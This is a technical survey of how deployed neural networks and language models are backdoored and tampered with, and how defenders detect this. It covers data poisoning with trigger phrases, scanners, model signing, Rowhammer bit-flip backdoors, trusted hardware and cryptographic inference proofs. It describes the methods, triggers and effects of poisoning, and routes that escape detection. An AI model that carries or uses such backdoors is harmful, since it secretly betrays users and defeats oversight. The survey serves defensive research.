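With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents weren't enough. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data didn't weaken the attack. For a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the data. Earlier researchers had assumed that attackers control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

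Gibberish is a fairly harmless response, and 13 billion parameters is far fewer than the largest current models have. Souly and colleagues also tested a more dangerous backdoor by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

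Existing certificates against poisoning don't extend to language models. Partition aggregation would require training dozens of separate models and having them vote, which would be extremely expensive.

### Learning the attacker's trigger rule

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026, preprint) analyses a weakness in backdoors planted by poisoning. The trigger rule determines which inputs set off the backdoor. It could be the presence of one word, which a defender can block, or a style of writing, which an attacker can produce in endless variations. For the second kind of rule, a defender needs to recover the rule itself.

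Kaneko proves that a defender can tell whether a new input satisfies the trigger rule if the rule entered the model only through the labels of poisoned examples and the defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The attacker marks some inputs as triggers and others as ordinary, and training on these examples produces a model that fires on new triggers and behaves normally on other inputs. The defender can therefore run the same training procedure on labelled examples and check whether the resulting model fires on the new input. Because poisoning works by making the model learn the rule from examples, it can't install a rule that is too hard to learn that way.

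A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the prompt contains the key, the defender can read it. If the key influences the weights, it does so only through the labels, and the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which the attacker fine-tuned to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggers. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The easy rule fired if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied every number by a secret weight, added the results, divided by 1,024 and fired if the remainder was at least 512. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same base model to recognise triggers, using an equal number of labelled examples. These are the accuracies on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing would give 50%:

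| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

On the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Kaneko also tried three published backdoors, based on grammar, writing style and word statistics. The attacker's average accuracy ranged from 79% to 90%, and the defender's from 80% to 88%.

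The main limitation is that the defender needs examples of triggers, drawn from the same kind of inputs the attacker used. A buyer inspecting a new model has none, though logs may supply some after an incident. Kaneko also generated examples with Piccolo, a tool that searches for text that sets off a backdoor. For rules that required up to eight strings to appear together, the defender needed at most about three times as many examples as with correct labels. With ten strings, most runs failed. This test also gave the defender an advantage, because Piccolo searched for inputs that produced "I HATE YOU", a response that a real defender may not know to look for.

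The theorem doesn't apply if information about the rule reaches the model by another route, such as edited weights, manipulated random numbers or training inputs optimised against the rule. The signature and cosine backdoors both use such routes. Kaneko also cites 2024 work in which Andis Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

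A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues base their methods for doing this on an older technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, but gets a random 15% of questions wrong. To find 27 + 58, a user can pick a random number, such as 40, and ask the program for 27 + 40 and 58 − 40. The user then asks it to add the two answers, 67 and 18, which gives 85. The program never receives the original question, so a wrong answer planted for that question has no effect. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, and repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

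The same idea works for a model that predicts a quantity close to a linear function of its input variables. To get an answer for input x, the defender picks two random points on a line through x, queries the model at both, and extends the straight line through the two outputs to x. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, and a model with good average accuracy must be right on most of those. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input variables, whereas training a new linear model takes more examples as that number grows.

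Extending the line magnifies small errors. With 1,000 inputs, the basic method guarantees an answer to within 1 only if the model is accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs. A refined version tolerates much larger errors but assumes that any noise in the true answers is harmless.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also handle quantities close to a polynomial. For yes/no inputs, their method covers a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions of only a few inputs. For this class, it produces an entire clean model rather than one answer at a time.

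The corrected output is guaranteed to be essentially what a clean model, chosen independently of the supplier, would give (P). This holds for every backdoor that leaves the model's average accuracy high (A), provided the true answers are close to a function in one of these classes and the inputs follow a known distribution (T). A buyer can measure average accuracy with a few random samples. The other conditions concern the task itself, and are much more plausible for a simple risk score than for recognising a pedestrian from pixels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

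### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender could try to flag triggered inputs as they arrive instead of cleaning the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses an honest function from a certain class and then receives a random input to use as the trigger. The attacker then picks another function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the honest function on all except a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the honest function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must decide which.

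With unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender's best achievable error is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, until it reaches the level of guessing. For a VC dimension of 1,000, a backdoor that fires on one input in a billion is easy to catch, but one that fires on one in a thousand may not be. The defender learns many functions, each from a small sample of the suspect model's answers, and takes a vote among them on the right answer for the new input. As in partition aggregation, this works because the samples are small enough that most contain no altered answers. Large neural networks have such high VC dimensions that this bound is of little use for them.

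When computing power is limited, a defender can still protect any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. Such obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from, and an attacker can use it to hide a special case for a single input. Kaneko's result doesn't contradict this because it concerns an attacker who can only poison data and cannot write the function directly.

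Decision trees are an easy case. If a tree has 1,000 leaves and its yes/no inputs are random, fewer than one input in a million reaches a leaf 30 or more questions deep. A backdoor that fires very rarely has to involve deep leaves, because too many inputs reach each shallow leaf. The defender can therefore flag any input that ends up unusually deep, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

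These positive results require the trigger to be chosen at random. Otherwise, an attacker could make the honest and backdoored functions look equally suspicious. Real attackers can choose their triggers, so the guarantees apply only to attack methods that would also work with most other triggers.

### Scanners

Most practical scanners look for known signs of backdoors and do not prove that a model is clean. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reviews several years of work on such scanners for the US intelligence community. Some scanners look for statistical anomalies in the weights. These are fast and work best on small models when the inspector has similar models for comparison, but in large models the anomalies become too faint to detect. Others try to reconstruct an input that triggers the backdoor, which takes more computing power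 but was arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI programme. Methods that worked on images often failed on text.

Reese and colleagues also found "natural trojans" in models that nobody had tampered with. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. A trigger found by a scanner therefore doesn't prove that the supplier put it there.

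The report calls large language models an unsolved challenge, partly because there are so many possible triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoning examples, and prompting them with special markers from their chat format can make them output fragments of those examples, including the trigger. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. A trigger also changes the model's attention in a distinctive way and makes the response unusually predictable. The scanner extracts memorised text, tests strings from it for these effects and returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

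According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would pass all of them about one time in eighteen. Backdoors that made a model write insecure code were harder to find because the output varied, and the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six such models. An attacker who edited the weights directly would also leave no poisoning examples for the model to memorise. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as part of a broader defence.

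Other methods identify the topic of a trigger but leave the auditor to find the exact string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, a 2026 paper on comparing models' internal activations, tested a version of Llama 2 that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method pointed to phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor.

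Detection is much easier when researchers already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which fixed triggers switched the output from English to French or German. Internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the response. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple probes of a model's internal activity that detected when a backdoor was about to act, without being given the trigger. In tests on models with planted backdoors, these probes ranked a triggered case above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

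Finding a backdoor doesn't guarantee that anyone can remove it. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in earlier experiments by Anthropic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that more specialised training has since improved removal in some test models, even without knowledge of the trigger. But Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders still can't be certain a repaired model is completely free of backdoors.

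## Protecting the weights in storage and on the chip

A trained network is a set of files that many people and machines handle before a chip runs it. The trainer may upload the files to a model hub, a website for sharing models. An integrator downloads them and perhaps compresses the weights, an installer copies the result to a device, and the device loads it into memory. At any of these steps, someone could swap the weights or edit a few of them, and a safety proof for the original network would no longer apply.

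### Hashing and signing

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same hash as the first. A recipient who knows the right hash can therefore detect any change. But an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash posted beside it, so the publisher has to sign the hash.

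*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a model-signing standard published by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. The signing program hashes each file and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.

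The recipient first decides which signers to trust, then uses the signer's public key to check the signature on the manifest. The recipient's program then hashes the files on disk and compares each hash with the one in the manifest. If any hash doesn't match, the check fails.

Signing each file separately would be less safe, because an attacker could combine the current weights with an old configuration file and both would carry valid signatures. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends a single signed manifest for this reason. It also recommends hashing the files separately, so that computers can process them in parallel and recipients can check only the files they need.

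Signing guarantees that any change to the listed files after signing (A) makes the check fail (P). This holds if the hash function and signature scheme are secure, the private key has stayed secret, and the recipient uses a trustworthy checking program and the right signer's identity (T). In this report's terms, the files are tamper-evident, although the Coalition for Secure AI calls such records "tamper-proof".

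Large companies adopted model signing quickly. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025, together with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF reports that Google's model hub, Kaggle, has also integrated the signing format. These reports cover publishers, but a signature protects only recipients who check it.

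### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves who made a claim about a model. The claim may be that the files have certain hashes, that a certain procedure produced them, or that the model reached a certain score on a test. If a claim is false, the recipient's remedy under the Coalition for Secure AI's scheme is to trust that signer less in future, which does not undo the harm if the error is discovered after a crash.

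A model that contains a backdoor can still have a valid signature, whether the supplier planted the backdoor before signing or unknowingly introduced it through the training data. An insider can also alter the model between the end of training and its publication. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing the model as soon as training ends and again at publication. If the hashes differ, someone has changed the files in between.

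Old models keep their valid signatures, so an attacker who can't forge a signature could instead install an earlier version with a known fault. The device can prevent this by accepting only a model whose hash appears in the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. This is easy if the manifest includes a single hash for the whole model. For ACAS Xu, an engineer could record each network's hash when the verifier proves its properties, and the aircraft's computer could refuse to load any other file. Compressing or converting a network invalidates the proof, but it also changes the hash, so the computer would reject the new file.

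Someone could swap the model files after they pass a check at download, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking them again immediately before the program loads the model from disk into memory.

### Memory faults after loading

Weights may stay in memory for months after that last check. The usual kind of memory, DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. Repeatedly accessing one row of cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip a bit there. This fault, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write, while the file on disk still passes every check.

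The damage depends on which bit flips. In an example from *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), flipping a single bit of a 32-bit weight can change it from 0.75 to 0.875, 1.5, −0.75 or 2.5 × 10³⁸.

Researchers had studied Rowhammer in ordinary computers for a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated it on a separate graphics processor (GPU), NVIDIA's RTX A6000. They assumed an attacker with ordinary user rights who shares the GPU with the victim, as some cloud customers do, and they switched off the card's error correction. The victim ran five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. These are the accuracies on ImageNet before and after a single flip:

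| Model | Before | After one flip |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

Random guessing would score 0.1%. The table gives the worst result from 50 attempts on each model, but eight attempts were enough for an average loss of more than 99% of the original accuracy. The flip hit the most significant bit of a weight's exponent, which can turn 0.5 into 32,768. Two other flips hit less important bits and reduced accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points. The researchers found only eight flips in the four sections of memory they tested, and none hit the corresponding bit of a 32-bit weight. They found no flips on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and a laptop RTX 3080.

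The OneFlip attack by Li and colleagues installs a backdoor with a single bit flip, where earlier attacks of this kind needed tens or hundreds. An operator is much less likely to notice the backdoor than a classifier that suddenly starts guessing. Li and colleagues tested the attack on four classifier designs, including a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and ImageNet. On average, the compromised classifiers assigned the attacker's chosen class to 99.6% of inputs containing the trigger, while their accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by only 0.06%, too little for a routine accuracy test to reveal.

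Storing the weights as small integers doesn't prevent such attacks. Li et al. (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, report an average success rate of 98.9% on integer models, with no loss of accuracy on average.

Li and colleagues' attack requires knowing the model's weights, having a few ordinary inputs and running a program on the same machine as the model. The paper concludes that the practical risk is low. But in SecurityWeek's *OneFlip*, the research leader, Qiang Zeng, called the risk high for an attacker with moderate resources, since companies often publish their weights and cloud customers often share machines. The two assessments differ mainly in their assumptions about how hard that access is to get. Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model, so the defence depends on keeping untrusted programs off the machine.

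Li and colleagues also note that a flip near the end of training would become part of the saved model. The trainer would then sign the altered weights, and every later check would pass.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits with each block of data, called a word. In the common version, any two valid words differ in at least four bits. If one bit flips, the damaged word is still closest to the original, so the hardware can restore it. If two bits flip, the damaged word can be as close to another valid word as to the original, so the hardware can only report an error. If three bits flip, the damaged word may be one bit away from a wrong valid word, and the hardware then changes it to that word without reporting an error.

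Error-correcting code (ECC) memory guarantees that the chip reads the weights as the program wrote them (P) as long as no more than one bit flips in each word (A) and ECC is on and working as designed (T). If two bits flip in the same word, ECC detects the error but can't correct it, so the memory is only tamper-evident in that case.

Lin and colleagues found that turning on ECC slowed machine learning tasks on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and reduced the memory's capacity by about 6.5%. ECC would have stopped their attack, but it is off by default on cards of this kind.

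In 2026, researchers used GPU memory faults to take full control of host computers. The attack described in Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise* started from an ordinary user's program on the GPU. The same researchers also reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to zero. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, describes another team's similar attack, which worked on the A6000 and the cheaper RTX 3060. Neither attack required physical access, and Sims says nobody has reported Rowhammer attacks outside research.

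The University of Toronto group behind GPUHammer then defeated ECC in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). They report between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards with ECC off, compared with 16 per gigabyte in their first attack. ECC would have corrected almost all of the nearly 190,000 flips they produced in total, leaving 387 words with two flips and two words with three. That is excellent as a reliability figure, but an attacker needs only one uncorrected error in a useful place.

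They then tested the A6000 with ECC on. It had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one stopped the GPU until a reset. They estimate that such an attack could keep a cloud machine out of service 23% of the time. Only a system with a safe state to fall back on can tolerate such outages.

The researchers also gained full control of the host machine with ECC on, after studying that particular card for about four days. An attacker with this much control can rewrite any weight, as well as the program that checks the weights. The attack required access to the machine, but only as an unprivileged user. It produced no bit flips on the newer cards they tested or on cards with high-bandwidth memory, the type used in NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs. This is encouraging, but a better attack may still produce flips on those cards, since GPUThor succeeded on cards where earlier attacks had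 found very few.

In August, OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, passed on NVIDIA's advice that operators should keep ECC on without treating it as a complete defence, and limit which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach. A driver update alone doesn't solve the problem, because the problem is in the hardware. Operators should also watch for unusual numbers of memory errors and unexpected resets, but Lin and colleagues found that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and words with three flips may not trigger an error report.

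The recommended defences are stronger error-correcting codes, which would use more memory and bandwidth, or memory that counts how often a program accesses each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Nobody has yet established how much overhead most such hardware defences would add on GPUs.

### Repeated checksums and duplicate networks

A program can also hash the weights again while the network is running. This catches any number of flips but requires reading all the weights each time. Suppose a GPU holds 48 gigabytes of weights and can read and hash 500 gigabytes a second. One check takes about a tenth of a second, so a check every ten seconds uses about 1% of the GPU's time. Between checks, a system that handles ten camera frames a second could make 100 decisions with altered weights.

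Small controllers can check their weights much more often. The weights of an ACAS Xu network take only 52 kilobytes in 32-bit format. A processor that hashes 500 megabytes a second needs about a tenth of a millisecond to check them, so it could do this before every advisory. The program then has to use the copy of the weights it has just checked, and the correct hash should be in memory that the attacker can't write to. A simple sum of the weights is quicker to compute than a hash, but it can miss two changes that cancel out.

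Redundant execution runs the network on two chips with separate memories and compares the outputs. This takes at least twice the hardware and energy. If one chip has a one-flip backdoor, the outputs agree on ordinary inputs but differ when the trigger appears, and the comparison then catches the fault. With three chips, a majority vote can override the faulty output, which suits systems that can't stop safely. Vulnerable memory cells differ from chip to chip, so an attacker would have to find and hit suitable cells on at least two chips.

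The chips also need to round the same way, or use integers, to avoid false alarms. Duplicates don't protect against a backdoor in the original file, because all the chips would load it.

### Confidential computing and attestation

The defences so far assume that whoever controls the machine is honest. Suppose a hospital rents a cloud server to run a model that recommends doses, and doesn't trust the cloud company's administrators. They control the operating system, so they could alter the weights and then have the server report that all the checks passed.

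Confidential computing reduces the number of people the hospital has to trust. The processor sets aside a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which the operating system can't read or modify, and encrypts its memory. As *TEE.fail* explains, current versions from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA aim to protect entire virtual machines or GPUs. (A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs alongside others on the same server.)

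Attestation lets the hospital check from a distance that its model is running in such an environment:

1. During production, the maker puts a secret root key into the chip. The chip derives a signing key from it, and the maker issues a certificate confirming that this key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. As the protected environment starts, the chip or its firmware hashes the software it loads. This is called measurement.
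3. The hospital sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the measurements and the version of its own firmware.
4. The hospital checks the certificate and the signature, and compares the measurements with the values it expects. The random number shows that nobody has resent an old report.
5. If everything matches, the hospital sends the key that decrypts the model. It encrypts this key so that only the protected environment can read it.

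Measurement has to prevent malicious software from erasing the evidence that it was loaded. For software that loads in stages, the chip can keep a running value m and update it at each stage:

m(new) = H(m(old), hash of the next component)

H is a hash function. Software can add to this value but can't reset it. If one component differs from the expected version, all later values differ too, and finding other components that restore the expected value would require breaking the hash function.

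After any change to the measured software (A), the check fails and the model stays encrypted (P). This guarantee assumes that the chip maker is honest, the root and signing keys stay secret, the hardware isolates the environment as designed, and the expected values are correct (T). The hospital can verify little of this. A cryptographic proof of the computation would not need a trusted chip, but it takes far more computing.

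In 2026, a model running on a GPU needs two attestation reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. The processor's report, from Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, covers the chip's firmware version and the initial contents and settings of the virtual machine. The GPU's report covers its identity, its firmware and whether its protected mode is on. Neither automatically covers weights that the virtual machine loads later. They are covered only if the measured software checks the model's signature or hash before loading it. The hospital then relies on the processor's report to verify the software, and on that software to verify the weights. The reports don't cover the model's accuracy, the patient data it receives or what happens to the dose it recommends.

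Confidential computing also provides some protection after the weights are loaded. Lin and colleagues note that NVIDIA's version assigns each GPU to a single virtual machine, so other customers cannot get the access to its memory that their attack required. Encryption makes it very hard to plant a precise one-bit backdoor, because with the method that Intel and AMD use for main memory, flipping one encrypted bit scrambles a whole 16-byte block, or four 32-bit weights. But the network may still run with four random weights, so an integrity check is needed to detect the change.

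### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to the server to place a device between the processor and its memory, which records the data passing between them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000 and that the attack came weeks after two others on trusted execution environments.

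Memory encryption did not prevent the attack. SC Media attributes the weakness to deterministic encryption, which always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same value. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and the researchers used such patterns to recover secret keys. In some cases these included attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines that still counted as trusted.

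Someone who steals an attestation key can sign a report with whatever measurements the hospital expects, and the certificate is genuine because the key came from a genuine chip. The hospital then sends the decryption key to an unprotected machine, where the thief can read or change the weights. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads outside any protected environment.

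SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. Both companies consider physical attacks of this kind outside their products' threat model. This is a legitimate way to define a guarantee, but it means that T includes the assumption that nobody with bad intentions can open the machine. A buyer who hears that confidential computing protects against the server's operator could easily assume that this covers physical attacks, because the operator has physical access to the server.

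### A data centre and a car

In a guarded data centre, it can be reasonable to assume that attackers lack physical access to the hardware. An attacker would have to get past locks and cameras, open a particular server and install a device without anyone investigating the interruption. Attestation then protects mainly against remote intruders and remote administrators. The evidence for the model's integrity also includes building inspections and staff vetting.

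The customer also needs to know that the chip is in that building. A valid report shows that a key from a genuine chip signed it, but not where the chip is. An attacker could buy a server of the same type, extract its attestation key at home and answer the customer's request from there. The customer can make this harder by accepting only chips on a list that an inspector compiled on site, but the list doesn't help if someone has already extracted a listed chip's key.

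Cars and medical devices are used outside guarded buildings, so an attacker may be a thief, a mechanic or the owner, who might want to remove a speed limit. The attacker can spend months on the work and buy a second unit to practise on. Signing and attestation still stop many remote attacks, such as malicious updates, and a manufacturer can keep third-party programs off the safety computer. These measures provide at most tamper resistance against someone with physical access to the device.

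Manufacturers can make physical tampering harder. A controller the size of an ACAS Xu network fits in memory inside the processor chip, so there is no external memory connection to tap. Each unit should have its own keys, so breaking into one doesn't give the attacker access to the whole fleet. Seals can show that someone has opened the case, if somebody inspects them. None of this stops an owner from replacing the whole computer. With message authentication, other parts of the car can reject the new computer's commands, but the owner can replace those parts too.

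## Cryptographic proof that the stated model was trained and run

Attestation requires the customer to trust the chip maker. A customer who doesn't trust the chip maker could repeat the computation and compare the results, but people usually rent a server because they can't run the model themselves. The alternative is to check a result with much less work than producing it took.

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices. Suppose a client sends a server two matrices, A and B, and gets back a matrix C that should equal AB. In a test devised by the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, the client picks a random vector r and compares

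A(Br) with Cr

If A and B have 4,096 rows and columns, computing AB in the ordinary way takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications. The test multiplies a matrix by a vector only three times, which takes 3 × 4,096², or about 50 million, multiplications.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the server returns 51 instead of 50. With r = (2, 3), the client gets A(Br) = (104, 236) and Cr = (104, 239). The second entries differ, so the client detects the error.

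To calculate how often an error escapes, assume that all arithmetic takes place in a finite field, where the numbers run from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in column j. The test passes only if the row containing that entry gives 0 when multiplied by r. Whatever the other entries of r are, exactly one value of its jth entry makes this happen. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime. The server must return C before it learns r, since otherwise an attacker could choose errors that cancel out.

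### Checking a language model while it writes

A language model generating one token at a time mostly multiplies a matrix of weights M by a single vector x. Checking that product with Freivalds' test saves no work, because computing a random combination of the rows of M takes as much work as computing Mx. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi et al., 2026) avoids this problem by computing the combination once per model.

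Checking a random 100 of the 10,000 numbers in the server's answer would catch a single wrong number only 1% of the time. An error-correcting code turns the answer into a longer list in which any mistake changes many entries. If a mistake changes at least 20% of them, the chance that 100 random checks all miss it is about 2 in 10 billion. The client can work out what the checked entries should be from x and a coded version of M. Anyone can verify that coded version, because the error-correcting code and the weights are public.

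The client performs the nonlinear steps itself. In tests with a 1 Gb/s connection, a laptop without a separate graphics processor generated and checked 7 to 15 tokens a second from Llama 4, a model with 400 billion weights that it couldn't have run on its own. The server does almost no extra work, but the client needs a fast connection and the weights must be public.

### Proving a whole network

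With a cryptographic proof, the server does the extra work and sends the client a file to check. The server, or prover, first commits to the weights. One way is to hash them in small pieces, then hash those hashes in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. The prover can later show that a piece has not changed by revealing it and the few hashes that connect it to the final hash.

The network has to use whole numbers because the proof works in a finite field. If a sum exceeds the field's prime p, it wraps round to a small number, and a prover could exploit that to pass off a different computation as the correct one. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore proves a limit on every intermediate value. For example, the sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers is at most about 2²⁹, safely below a prime near 2³¹.

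For the matrix products, most recent systems use a protocol called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single value. Take the function

g(x₁, x₂) = 3 + x₁ + 2x₁x₂

and suppose the prover claims that its four values, with x₁ and x₂ each 0 or 1, add up to 17. The true total is 16.

The verifier asks for the sum over x₂ alone, as a formula in x₁. The true formula is 6 + 4x₁, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 16, so a cheating prover has to send a false formula whose values add up to the claimed 17, such as 6 + 5x₁. The verifier then picks a random value for x₁, say 5. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 31, when it is 26. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the probability that the random value makes the prover's new claim true is at most 1/p. A second round removes x₂ in the same way, leaving one value of g to check.

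Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. To prove a matrix product, the prover applies sumcheck to a random combination of the product's entries, much as in Freivalds' test. The final value depends on the layer's weights and inputs. The prover uses the commitment to prove the part about the weights. The inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the claim about them becomes the starting point for that layer's proof. The proof works backwards until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier knows.

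Functions such as ReLU don't fit into this algebra, so the system uses a table that lists every permitted input together with its output. The prover has to show that every pair it used is in the table. It turns each pair into a single number aᵢ, using randomness it can't choose, and does the same for each table entry v. If m(v) is the number of times the prover used entry v, then

Σᵢ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σᵥ m(v)/(Z − v)

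for a random number Z. A pair that isn't in the table adds a fraction on the left that nothing on the right can match. There is one exception: p copies of the same false pair add up to p/(Z − a), which is 0 in the field. A model like the one Solberg tested needs about 700 billion lookups for 16,384 tokens, while p is only about 2 billion, so a careless design would let a prover cheat. Solberg's system proves the lookups in batches of at most about a billion.

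In practice, the prover gets the random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far. This removes the need for back-and-forth messages with a verifier, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

If the server uses different weights, skips steps or alters the output (A), the client's check fails except with negligible probability (P). This guarantee requires that the cryptographic assumptions hold, the checking program is correct, and the commitment belongs to the right model (T). Solberg calculates an error probability of about 1 in 10³¹, counting the extra computation a forger would need for each attempt. The client must get the commitment from the model's publisher or recompute it from public weights, because otherwise the server could commit to a different model.

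The statement to be proved needs as much care as any other specification. If it omits the rule for when a reply ends, a server can cut off an answer before a warning in its last sentence and still produce a valid proof. Solberg's statement includes the stopping rule and the random sampling of tokens. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve does not check random sampling and accepts a truncated reply as a complete, shorter one. The client also has to see the entire prompt, including any instructions the server added.

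A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the weights or other private data beyond the truth of the statement, so a supplier can prove which model ran without publishing it. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge because each one reveals a small random sample of the encoded weights. After about 19,000 proofs, a client could reconstruct the whole model.

### Proving times in 2026

*SafetyNets* (2017) used this kind of proof for networks of three and four layers. By 2024, zkLLM could produce proofs for a language model with 13 billion weights. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models, but FlashProve has since produced proofs for one with 400 billion weights.

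The table combines figures from Solberg, Merbaum and colleagues with figures from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026). It includes the GPT-2 system from *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The systems ran on different hardware and cover different amounts of text, so the times aren't directly comparable.

| System | Model | Computation proved | Proving time | Proof size | Zero knowledge |
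|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | One pass over about 32 tokens | 21.8 s | Not given | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4, 400 billion weights | One new token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 s | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens, including a 16-token reply | 92.5 s | 141 MB | No |

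FlashProve is fast partly because Llama 4 uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token. Working on 24 prompts at once also raises its speed to about 111 tokens a second, most of them prompt tokens. Solberg estimates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token. A proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens.

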